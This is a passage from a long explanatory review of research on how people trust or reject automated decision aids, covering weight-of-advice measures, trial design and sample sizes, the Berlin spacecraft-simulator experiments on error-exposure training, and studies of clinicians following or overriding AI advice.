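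A rough correction uses accuracy in the practice rounds, where the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, hardly better than guessing. If they did as well in the real rounds, the cadets rejected correct advice in about 30 of the 59 cases where they had started out wrong, or half the time. The public did so in about 304 of 382 cases, or 80%. The practice rounds had no time limit, so these are only guesses. Still, the two groups had the same rate of "aversion" but may have responded very differently to advice that could have helped them.

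Even a real rejection may not come from distrust of algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust from a person's confidence in their first answer. The cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from the AI as from the human analyst, which suggests they were reluctant to take advice from anyone. Nobody measured their behaviour both before and after they saw the AI fail, so the experiment can't show aversion in the narrow sense.

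Asking doctors for a first answer may make them more attached to it, as the Fort Sill experiments suggested, and it doesn't match practice at the many hospitals that show the program's report straight away. One solution is to have doctors read some cases alone and others with the program as they normally would. The first set shows how accurate they are without help, and the second shows how accurate they will be at work.

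### Doses and other numerical estimates

When a program recommends a number, the doctor can move part of the way towards it. *Weight of advice*, the measure used in the experiment on sandbags and flood levels, is:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the doctor adopted it completely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that the average weight in such studies is typically 0.3, so people usually favour their own estimates.

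*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, points out that the ratio is undefined when the doctor's first estimate equals the program's advice, because this means dividing by zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that it is also unstable when the two are close. For example, if the doctor's first estimate is 13.9 units of insulin, the advice is 14, and the final dose is 13, the weight is −9. A single response like that can badly distort an average. Researchers can decide in advance to leave out cases in which the first estimate and the advice are very close, but they should report how many they leave out.

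Averages can mislead even without such outliers. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reports that general practitioners gave the algorithm's estimate an average weight of 0.54, about the same as their own, although they ignored it completely in 29% of responses. If the average fell to 0.4 after a course, everyone could have become a little more cautious, or a few people could have stopped using the algorithm altogether. The hospital would need to respond differently in each case.

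Weight of advice also doesn't show whether the advice deserved any weight. A doctor who first estimates 10 units, sees a recommendation of 14 and settles on 12 has moved too little if the right dose is 14, and shouldn't have moved at all if it is 10. A course planner should compare the weight doctors give to good and bad advice, and check whether their final doses are closer to the right ones than their first estimates were. Slightly wrong advice can still help. If the right dose is 15, a recommendation of 14 is closer than a first estimate of 10.

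### Why trust ratings are not enough

Doctors' ratings of how far they trust a program are much easier to collect than results from testing them on hundreds of cases, but they predict behaviour poorly. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on checking facts with an AI, people who reported more trust followed its advice more often overall, but their ratings explained only 18% of the variation. Within each of the three groups that saw a particular kind of explanation, people who reported more trust followed the AI less, clearly in two groups and weakly in the third. A hospital that used such ratings to compare doctors who had taken the same course could get the order backwards.

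Ratings can also miss a change in behaviour. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, had 272 people judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Most of them had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw either its confidence or its past accuracy for similar people. Those who saw confidence or accuracy followed correct advice more often than those who saw only the answer. They also followed wrong advice less often when the displayed confidence or accuracy was low. Yet the groups gave similar ratings of how much they trusted and understood the AI.

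A questionnaire is still useful for finding out which of the reasons described earlier, such as doubt that the program can learn, explains a change in behaviour.

### Designing the test

The experiment on incomes has several features worth copying. It included people who worked without the AI and gave everyone ten practice cases and forty test cases. The AI made mistakes at its real rate, on 8 of the 40 test cases. Behzad and colleagues also reported separately how often people followed right and wrong advice. People without the AI got 78% of the test cases right, compared with 79% for those who saw only its answers and 82.5% for those who also saw its confidence.

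The study also has weaknesses that a hospital should avoid. The researchers recruited the participants who worked without the AI separately instead of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also told participants after every case whether they had been right, so people kept learning during the test.

Giving people feedback during the test can change the result a great deal. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people showed no sign of knowing which assistant was reliable. If a hospital gives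 feedback during its test, doctors who never took the course will learn from the test, and the course will look less effective than it was.

A fair test of a course could run as follows:

1. Measure the program's accuracy on recent local patients, and agree on the relative cost of a missed disease and a false alarm.
2. Have all the doctors read one set of cases alone and another with the program, without feedback. This is the baseline.
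3. Assign doctors at random to the course or to a control session of the same length, such as an ordinary introduction to the program.
4. Test both groups on new cases, and record separately how they do when the program is right and when it is wrong.
5. Test them again with more new cases after several weeks of normal work.
6. Subtract the control group's change from the trained group's change in each row of the table, and put the results into the accuracy formula.

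The control group matters because doctors' habits also change for reasons unrelated to the course. If the trained doctors' share of right answers falls from 97% to 94% when the program is right, but the control group's falls from 97% to 95%, the course accounts for only one of the three points lost. The delayed test matters because a test on the afternoon of the course can't show whether a vivid failure has made doctors wary for a day or has led them to reject reports out of a habit they never have reason to change.

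The test should contain errors about as often as the program really makes them, whatever mix of cases the course uses. At an error rate of 10%, a doctor who reads 40 cases will meet only four errors. Making half the cases errors, as in the West Point study, would give each doctor more errors to judge, but doctors who notice that a program is wrong half the time have good reason to reject more of its advice, so their behaviour would no longer reflect how they treat the real program. The mix of diseases should be realistic for similar reasons. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines how an imbalance between common and rare outcomes affects whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

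Volunteers recruited online are a poor substitute for the doctors themselves. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices.

### How many readings a trial needs

A large change is easy to detect and a small one is hard, which creates a serious problem for trials of this kind. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from one share, *p*₁, to another, *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), each group needs about this many readings:

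*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose a course raises the share of the program's errors that doctors catch from 30% to 60%, but lowers their accuracy from 97% to 94% when the program is right. A study would need about 39 readings from each group on cases the program gets wrong to detect the benefit, and about 745 on cases it gets right to detect the harm, roughly 19 times as many.

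Losing even 3% of right answers can offset most of the benefit of catching more errors. With a program that is right 90% of the time, doctors catch 30 more errors per 1,000 cases but lose 27 of the 900 right answers, so they gain only three right answers overall. In a trial that measured only the errors caught, the gain would appear to be 30.

Researchers can easily run such a trial by accident. With 39 wrong reports and 39 right ones, they have only about a one in ten chance of detecting the harm. At a realistic error rate, 39 wrong reports come with 351 right ones, which raises the chance to slightly below half. They need about 830 readings per group to have a good chance of detecting both changes.

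Even that is too few, because the formula treats every reading as independent. Some doctors reject far more reports than others, so 36 readings from one doctor carry less information than one reading from each of 36 doctors. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of readings per doctor and *ρ* measures how alike one doctor's readings are. If each doctor reads 40 cases and the program gets 36 of them right, *m* is 36. With a *ρ* of 0.05, each group then needs about 2,050 readings instead of 745, or 57 doctors. Many departments don't have that many, so several hospitals may have to run the trial together. Using each doctor's own baseline can reduce the number needed.

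A small hospital can still learn something from a small trial if it reports the uncertainty. If both groups answer 97% correctly on 351 cases in which the program is right, the difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to an equal gain, even if the readings are independent. A loss of 2.5 points would cancel a gain of more than 22 points in errors caught. Before starting, the hospital should decide the largest loss it could accept. It should call the course safe only if the interval excludes a larger loss.

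## What training on failures did for control-room operators

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested error-exposure training on engineering students acting as control-room operators. The students managed the air supply of an imaginary spacecraft with help from an automated aid that was occasionally wrong. The researchers could see whether each student checked the evidence before accepting the aid's answer, and whether students who had seen the aid fail checked more carefully.

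### The spacecraft task

The simulator, called AutoCAMS, keeps a cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. It normally runs by itself, but occasionally a valve sticks open or a sensor fails. A red alarm then comes on, and the operator must find the cause and order the right repair from a menu. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the faulty part by hand. If the repair was the wrong one, the alarm stays red and the manual work continues. As side jobs, the operator also records the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicks on an icon as soon as it appears.

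The aid displays a diagnosis when the alarm comes on. In the most automated version, the operator only has to confirm it and the aid does the rest, so accepting a diagnosis takes little effort.

Checking takes more work, because the operator has to click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading, which disappears after ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so researchers know which readings each person opened before deciding and don't have to ask how careful they were. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings would settle each diagnosis. The simplest faults needed two readings, harder ones needed three or four, and the hardest needed two readings plus two test adjustments to the system. Someone who opened three of four necessary readings would score 75% for that fault.

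*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments with this simulator. In the first, 56 students either worked alone or had one of three versions of the aid. Students working alone diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly, and students with the aid got almost all of them right while the aid was correct. When the aid made its first mistake, 18 of the 42 students who had it followed the wrong diagnosis, although 13 of the 14 students working alone diagnosed the same fault correctly.

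The researchers had told all 42 participants that the aid was imperfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. That warning wasn't enough, so the next question is whether experiencing a failure does more.

### Wrong diagnoses and missed faults

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published an early test of training on failures, with 24 participants. Some saw a diagnostic aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that it might fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the aid more thoroughly. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the final test. That is about five people, too few to measure how much the training reduced mistakes.

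An aid can also fail by giving no alarm. In a companion experiment, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*) trained people on missed faults. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. They told the students that the aid could fail and to cross-check it. In training, the aid caught all ten faults for about half of the students and missed two of the ten for the rest. The experimenter went over the record of faults with each student in the second group so that nobody could overlook the misses.

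All the students then worked for 100 minutes and met 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Students who were only warned | Students who met misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute shortly before a fault, with no alarm on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
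| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to about eight of ten students in one group and two of eleven in the other. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, even in groups this small. The gap had almost gone by the second missed fault because the warned students had learned much the same lesson from the first, whereas training let people learn it before a missed fault could do any harm.

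Training on misses did not appear to help students catch a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end, 74% of students followed it, with hardly any difference between the two groups. This is a weak test of the training, because the warned students had also experienced two misses by then. The first nine faults are a better test, because the aid had not yet failed in the main session. During those faults, both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. With only 23 people, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest difference.

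This is reasonable, because in training the aid had missed faults but had never given a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues think it is good that people can distrust one function of a system and still trust another. They also cite earlier results showing the reverse pattern, in which people who had trained on wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more but did not watch the gauges more closely when there was no alarm. This is encouraging for anyone worried about overcorrection, since seeing one kind of failure did not make people distrust everything the aid did. But it also means that a course has to include each kind of failure that people are meant to catch.

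In a later experiment, researchers trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated control task and tested them a week later. During training, the aid was fully reliable, missed some faults, or misdiagnosed some, depending on the group. In the three-hour test, everyone encountered both a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults showed very high automation bias when they encountered the wrong diagnosis. Across the whole test, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. The three kinds of training had also produced different levels of trust, but those differences disappeared during the test.

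Training people only on problems the system missed could therefore leave them badly prepared for a wrong recommendation. They may even come to believe that whatever the system does report is right.

### One early failure

The largest Berlin experiment, the second that Manzey and colleagues report, tested 88 engineering students and used the most automated version of the aid. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes the preparation in more detail. The students spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and on another day they had to pass a 45-minute skills test to stay in the study. The aid was always right during a short practice session, but the researchers warned everyone to check every diagnosis.

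In the main session, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault for half of the students, chosen at random. For every student, it then gave either five correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, before making a mistake at the end. All the students believed the session would last two and a half hours, so they could not tell when it would end.

The table gives the number who followed the final wrong diagnosis.

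| Correct diagnoses just before the final mistake | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| Both combined | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Seeing one failure reduced the error rate from 20.4% to 4.5%. Manzey and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 3% of the time, but their method is approximate for counts this small. An exact test gives about 5%, and the true reduction could be from about 2 to 30 percentage points.

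Almost all of the difference comes from the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the early failure. After 20 correct diagnoses, the number of students who made errors differed by one between the two groups. With 22 students in each group, the error rates can't show whether the protection wears off within two hours.

The records of what students checked are better evidence that the effect lasts. In the two-hour sessions, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. The difference lasted throughout the session and did not clearly narrow.

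### Trust came back and the checking continued

The students also rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and was still low half an hour later, although the aid had been right five times since. Trust recovered slowly over the next ten diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for a wrong one. Even then, these students trusted the aid less than those who had never seen it fail.

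The operators kept checking almost everything as their trust recovered. A trainer who relied on a questionnaire might have concluded after two hours that the lesson was wearing off, but the click log showed that it wasn't. Error-exposure training ought to produce both trust and checking, because people can think well of an aid and still check it.

Manzey and colleagues expected experience to create two opposing feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis would raise trust and make checking seem less necessary, and people who skipped a check without harm would then skip more. A failure would have the opposite effect, and a much stronger one. The trust ratings fit this account well, but the behaviour fits only part of it. Students who had not seen a failure did not skip significantly more of the necessary readings as the session went on, and they were no more likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis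 after 20 correct ones than after five. Two hours may be too short for people to become careless.

The sharp fall and slow recovery match older work by Lee and Moray, who found that even one failure could considerably reduce operators' trust in an automatic system. Their operators ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could choose between automatic and manual control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* describes four experiments with such a plant, in which operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant manually.

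Lee and Moray proposed that operators choose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the controller with their confidence in running the plant by hand. On this account, an operator can lose some trust in the controller and still use it. In an invented example, a fault lowers an operator's trust from 8 to 6 out of 10. The operator would stay with automatic control if their confidence were 4, but would take over if it were 7.

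### Looking at the evidence and missing it

Eleven of the 88 students followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis, even though five of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of the five could not report them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Only one student had taken in all the contradictory evidence, and he couldn't clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 students who caught the mistake, 73 remembered what they had checked.

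The first 2012 experiment had produced similar evidence. Eleven of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings, but they spent no longer on each one than when the aid was right. Students who caught the mistake slowed down once the readings contradicted the aid.

A click log can make people look more careful than they are. Some students had learned to follow the steps of checking without really checking, and a course that rewards people for opening the right screens could teach the same habit. The final error rate shows whether the checking worked, so the limited evidence on errors after two hours matters even though checking stayed at 97.4%.

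### Why they checked the aid instead of dropping it

In the 2015 forecasting experiments, people who had seen a model's imperfect record were more likely to reject it altogether. But the spacecraft students who had seen the aid fail examined its diagnoses more closely and kept using it, probably because the two tasks gave people different ways to act on their doubts.

An operator who doubts a diagnosis can check it by opening a few gauges. In the first 2012 experiment, students with the aid took less than 30 seconds on average to get from the alarm to the correct repair order. A forecaster who doubts a model's prediction about an MBA student can't check it, because the outcome is years away or known only to the experimenter. The forecasters also had to accept all of the model's predictions or none, so they could act on even a small doubt only by rejecting the model entirely.

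Research on alarms supports this explanation. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied how people respond when no more than half of the alarms are genuine. When people could not check whether an alarm was genuine, most left a significant number unanswered. Letting them check greatly reduced this problem regardless of how much effort the check took, although the workload from other tasks made a difference.

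This is an inference from separate experiments that differed in many other ways. The spacecraft students had hours of training and knew from the start that the aid could be wrong. They saw one failure among many correct diagnoses, whereas the forecasters saw a model that was almost never exactly right. None of the alarm experiments tested whether seeing failures in training changes what people do later.

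The experiments could also detect only some of the ways people might react. The forecasters could not check any of the predictions, so they could not respond by checking more. The spacecraft students could reject any diagnosis, but the aid kept producing diagnoses. A student who stopped believing the aid and diagnosed every fault from scratch would have opened many of the same readings as a student who used the aid and checked it carefully.

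It is unlikely that many students who saw the early failure went on to diagnose faults without the aid. Doing so took considerably longer in the first 2012 experiment, but in the second, these students took about as long to respond to the aid's correct diagnoses as those who had not seen the failure. They seem to have started from the aid's diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it.

A direct test would be simple to run on the same simulator. All the students would use the same aid and could switch it off at any time. Half would see it fail early on, and half of each group would have locked gauges, so they couldn't check its diagnoses. If the explanation is right, students who see the failure should switch the aid off if their gauges are locked, but keep it on and check more if their gauges work. If they switch it off equally often whether or not the gauges are locked, the difference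 between the forecasters and the spacecraft students must have some other cause, such as their training.

The explanation, even if correct, applies only to tasks in which people can get decisive evidence. The gauges always clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis, but doctors can't expect evidence that clear from most chest films. People are also more likely to skip checks that take more effort. In the first 2012 experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system. Students with the most automated aid skipped the most steps on the hardest faults, usually by leaving out the adjustments.

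### What the extra caution may have cost

These results do not show how often the students rejected a correct diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues counted the cases in which people followed wrong advice and the checks they made, but did not report under-reliance in the second experiment, so that experiment cannot rule out overcorrection.

Rejecting slightly more of the aid's correct diagnoses would have been enough to cancel the benefit. In the two-hour session with an early failure, the aid was right 20 times and wrong twice, so the break-even ratio is 10 if all mistakes are equally bad. The combined figures suggest that the early failure made people 16 percentage points better at catching a wrong diagnosis. If so, a loss of 1.6 points on the correct diagnoses would cancel that gain. The 22 students in this group saw 440 correct diagnoses between them, so that loss amounts to about seven more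 wrongful rejections.

There is some reason to think they made fewer than that. Someone who doubts a correct diagnosis and opens the gauges finds readings that confirm it, so the only harm should be the time spent checking. In the first experiment, students who had the aid ordered the right repair almost every time the aid was correct, but they had not yet seen it fail.

The extra checking did not seem to slow the students down much. The two groups in the two-hour sessions did not differ clearly in how long they took to respond to a diagnosis, though with 22 students in each group, a delay of a few seconds could have gone unnoticed.

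Watching for missed faults takes more work, because it never stops. The students who had trained on misses opened 4.6 more readings a minute than the warned students. If they kept this up for all 100 minutes, they opened about 460 extra readings to guard against two missed faults. Bahner and colleagues did not report whether the students did worse on their two side jobs.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

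*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. But the Berlin experiments, all of which Manzey took part in, found that the right training experience reduces it.

The review and the experiments agree that instructions are not enough. Every student in the Berlin studies was told that the aid could fail, but between a fifth and three quarters of those who had never seen a wrong diagnosis still followed the first one they got. The review also says that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The students in the 2012 experiments practiced with the simulator for hours, and many of them still followed wrong advice.

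The evidence suggests that warnings and ordinary practice do little, while experiencing a failure reduces errors of the same kind for at least a short time. It doesn't prevent automation bias altogether. Two of the 44 students who had seen the aid misdiagnose a fault followed its next wrong diagnosis, and training on missed faults didn't protect people against wrong diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues evidently see no conflict between the review and the benefit of experiencing failures, because in 2012 they cited the review to support including failures in operator training.

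The size of the benefit is much harder to estimate. Among students who had not met a wrong diagnosis before, the share who followed one was 20.4% in the experiment with 88 students, about 43% in the first 2012 experiment and 74% in the study of missed faults, all on versions of the same simulator. The skills test that students had to pass may partly explain the low figure, but the experiments were not designed to explain the variation. People who already catch four in five wrong diagnoses have less to gain from training than people who catch one in four.

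All of these figures come from students with no experience of real control rooms, but professionals have the same problem. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. The pilots did better with correct advice than without the aid, and worse with wrong advice, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The experiment shows that pilots need help with wrong advice, but not that experiencing a failure would help them as much as it helped the students.

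Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the Berlin experiments also compressed into a few hours what normally takes months or years. The longest run of correct diagnoses in their 2012 study was 20, whereas an operator with a good aid might see hundreds before it makes a mistake.

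## How clinicians respond when AI is wrong

A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a mammogram often has little to check it against except the same mammogram, whereas the spacecraft operators had gauges. In experiments, many clinicians follow wrong advice and many reject correct advice, sometimes in the same session. Course planners most need to know whether seeing an AI fail changes how clinicians treat its next recommendation, but researchers know much less about this.

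### Following wrong advice

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The corresponding figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

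Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. They might not do so at work, where a patient depends on the answer and the AI should be wrong much less often than the study's 12 times in 40. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so part of each gap in accuracy may come from right suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm.

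A 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues isolates the harm better, because the same people read the same images with and without the AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms. Sánchez reports that on the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. These were omission errors, in which the AI marked nothing and the readers overlooked cancers they could often find unaided. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the set.

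A loss like that can still be worth accepting. Suppose an AI flags 90 of 100 cancers, and readers miss about three of the other ten that they would have found without it. The AI helps overall if it raises their detection rate on the 90 by more than about 3.6 percentage points. A large Swedish trial suggests that AI can produce a net gain in practice. Among 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. It also caught a larger share of all the cancers eventually diagnosed (80.5% against 73.8%), with no more false alarms. Those totals combine the cases the AI got right with the cases it got wrong, so readers may well have done better with the AI even though they followed some of its mistakes.

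Clinicians can be misled by bad advice from human experts as well as from AI. In 2021, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice about chest X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but the wrong advice still made them less accurate.

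Physicians with general training in AI can still be misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from a large language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others.

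Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so nobody knows how much accuracy untrained physicians would have lost. If they would have lost twice as much, the course helped a great deal. As Sánchez also notes, the trial shows neither how well the training works nor that it doesn't work.

Clinicians do better when the advice is plainly dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. For two of the six patients, the recommendation was unsafe, with far too much or far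 too little of one or both treatments.

The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out automatically. The study's summary gives 92%, which includes cases where the physician asked for a senior opinion. An extreme dose is easier to recognize than a slightly wrong mammogram rating, and the physicians had already chosen a dose of their own.

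The physicians don't seem to have caught the unsafe doses by rechecking the evidence. The 19 whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the AI's screen 37% more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but they did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor, or at the AI's explanations. They may have remembered enough about the patient not to need another look. But a physician who recognizes only implausible doses would have little protection against a plausible dose that is wrong for the patient.

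### Rejecting right advice

The same physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. In the simulation, one in three recommendations was unsafe. If only one in 100 were unsafe, physicians who behaved the same way would stop about 29 safe recommendations for every unsafe one they received. But stopping a safe recommendation isn't always a mistake, because doctors don't agree on the best doses for sepsis and the physician's own choice may have been just as good.

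In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

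The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's. They became more accurate when the AI's predictions were very confident and less accurate when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to these changes and identified two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

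An invented example shows how the two mistakes can occur together. Suppose that pneumonia is as likely as not before anyone looks at the film. A faint shadow then persuades the radiologist that the odds are 3 to 1 in favour, a 75% chance. The AI also gives odds of 3 to 1, but only because it has picked up the same shadow. Its estimate adds nothing, so the radiologist should stay at 75%. Someone who treats the AI as a second, independent witness will multiply the odds:

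3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%

A radiologist who gives the AI only half the weight of an independent witness multiplies by the square root of 3 instead:

3 × √3 ≈ 5.2 to 1, or 84%

This radiologist gives the AI less weight than the first and still ends up too confident. On another film, where the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, the same half weight would be too little. Agarwal and colleagues show that if underweighting the AI had been radiologists' only mistake, its estimates would still have improved their diagnoses. The AI can make a reading worse because radiologists treat its opinion and their own as independent. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore help on some films and do harm on others.

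The researchers calculate that until radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly, a hospital would do best to leave most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. They also find that assigning cases to a radiologist with AI help would make sense much more often if radiologists used the AI better, so successful training could be very useful. The experiment shows that radiologists under-rely on AI, but it doesn't show that they lose trust after errors, because it varied what information they had, not whether they had seen the AI fail.

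*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for both kinds of error. In the study, 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They did this with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. The paper reports that in nearly 16% of all decisions, the endoscopist's final answer was wrong although the AI was right. The other figures in the table come from the paper's detailed counts.

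| | Endoscopist's final answer right | Endoscopist's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right (880 decisions)** | 715 | 165 |
| **AI wrong (154 decisions)** | 55 | 99 |

The endoscopists were right in 68.7% of these 1,034 decisions without the AI and 74.5% with it, while the AI alone was right in 85.1%. When they disagreed with the AI, they corrected 55 of its mistakes but rejected 165 of its right answers.

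Roser and colleagues suggest that endoscopists would have judged about 16% more cases correctly if they had always followed the AI. This figure includes the 165 correct answers they would have gained but not the 55 they would have lost, so the net gain would have been 110 decisions, or 10.6 percentage points. That gain applies only to this set of videos, about half of which showed cancer or precancerous changes, a much larger share than endoscopists see in ordinary practice.

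The paper attributes the 165 errors to algorithm aversion, but it did not test that explanation. In 154 of them, the endoscopist had been wrong without the AI and stayed wrong despite its correct answer. In the other 11, the endoscopist gave up a right answer that the AI supported. (The paper's abstract reports that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect, but in the detailed counts the 9% is these 11 cases as a share of the 122 changes of mind.) When the endoscopists had been wrong alone and the AI was right, they corrected themselves 36% of the time, close to the 34% average that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets.

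The counts also don't support the idea that experts were especially averse. Roser and colleagues base this idea on how often experts changed a right answer to a wrong one, which happened five times among the four experts and six times among the 18 others. But when the AI was right, both groups ended up wrong in 19% of decisions. Participants who answered a survey rated the AI as fairly trustworthy. When asked why they had disregarded it, endoscopists often couldn't give a specific reason and said it "did not feel right".

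The AI's highlighting sometimes stayed steadily on one spot and sometimes flickered. It was steady in 82% of the cases where endoscopists switched from a wrong answer to a right one, but in only 37.5% of the cases where they switched from right to wrong. Flickering may therefore be a sign that the AI needs checking, although the study did not test whether endoscopists could learn to use it that way.

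Doctors can also be right to reject most of an AI's alerts. When researchers tested a widely used sepsis prediction program on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

How much accuracy doctors lose by rejecting good AI advice depends on how accurate they are alone, which may change once they are used to having help. In Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without it. The study did not assign procedures at random, so the patients or the season may explain some of the difference. But if the decline is real, a doctor who abandons an AI after years of use will have weaker skills than before, and a hospital that relies on an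 old measure of unaided accuracy will underestimate how much accuracy is lost when doctors reject good advice.

### What they do after seeing an error

None of these results shows how clinicians react once they know an AI has made a mistake. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) come closer in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, because they told participants after every case whether the AI had been right. The participants, 59 nurses and 9 physicians from an online panel, read 21 short fictional cases and accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation for each. They won points for accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, and lost points otherwise. The AI was right in only 10 of the 21 cases.

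Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or 50%, and rejected 112 of 680 right ones, or 16%. The 112 include 26 cases in which time ran out before the participant answered. Without those, the rejection rate is 13%.

Overall, they made the right choice 66% of the time, much better than the 48% they would have scored by accepting everything from this poor AI. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would have scored about 80% at the same acceptance rates, ten points worse than if they had accepted everything. This experiment can't show whether the participants would have adapted to a better AI.

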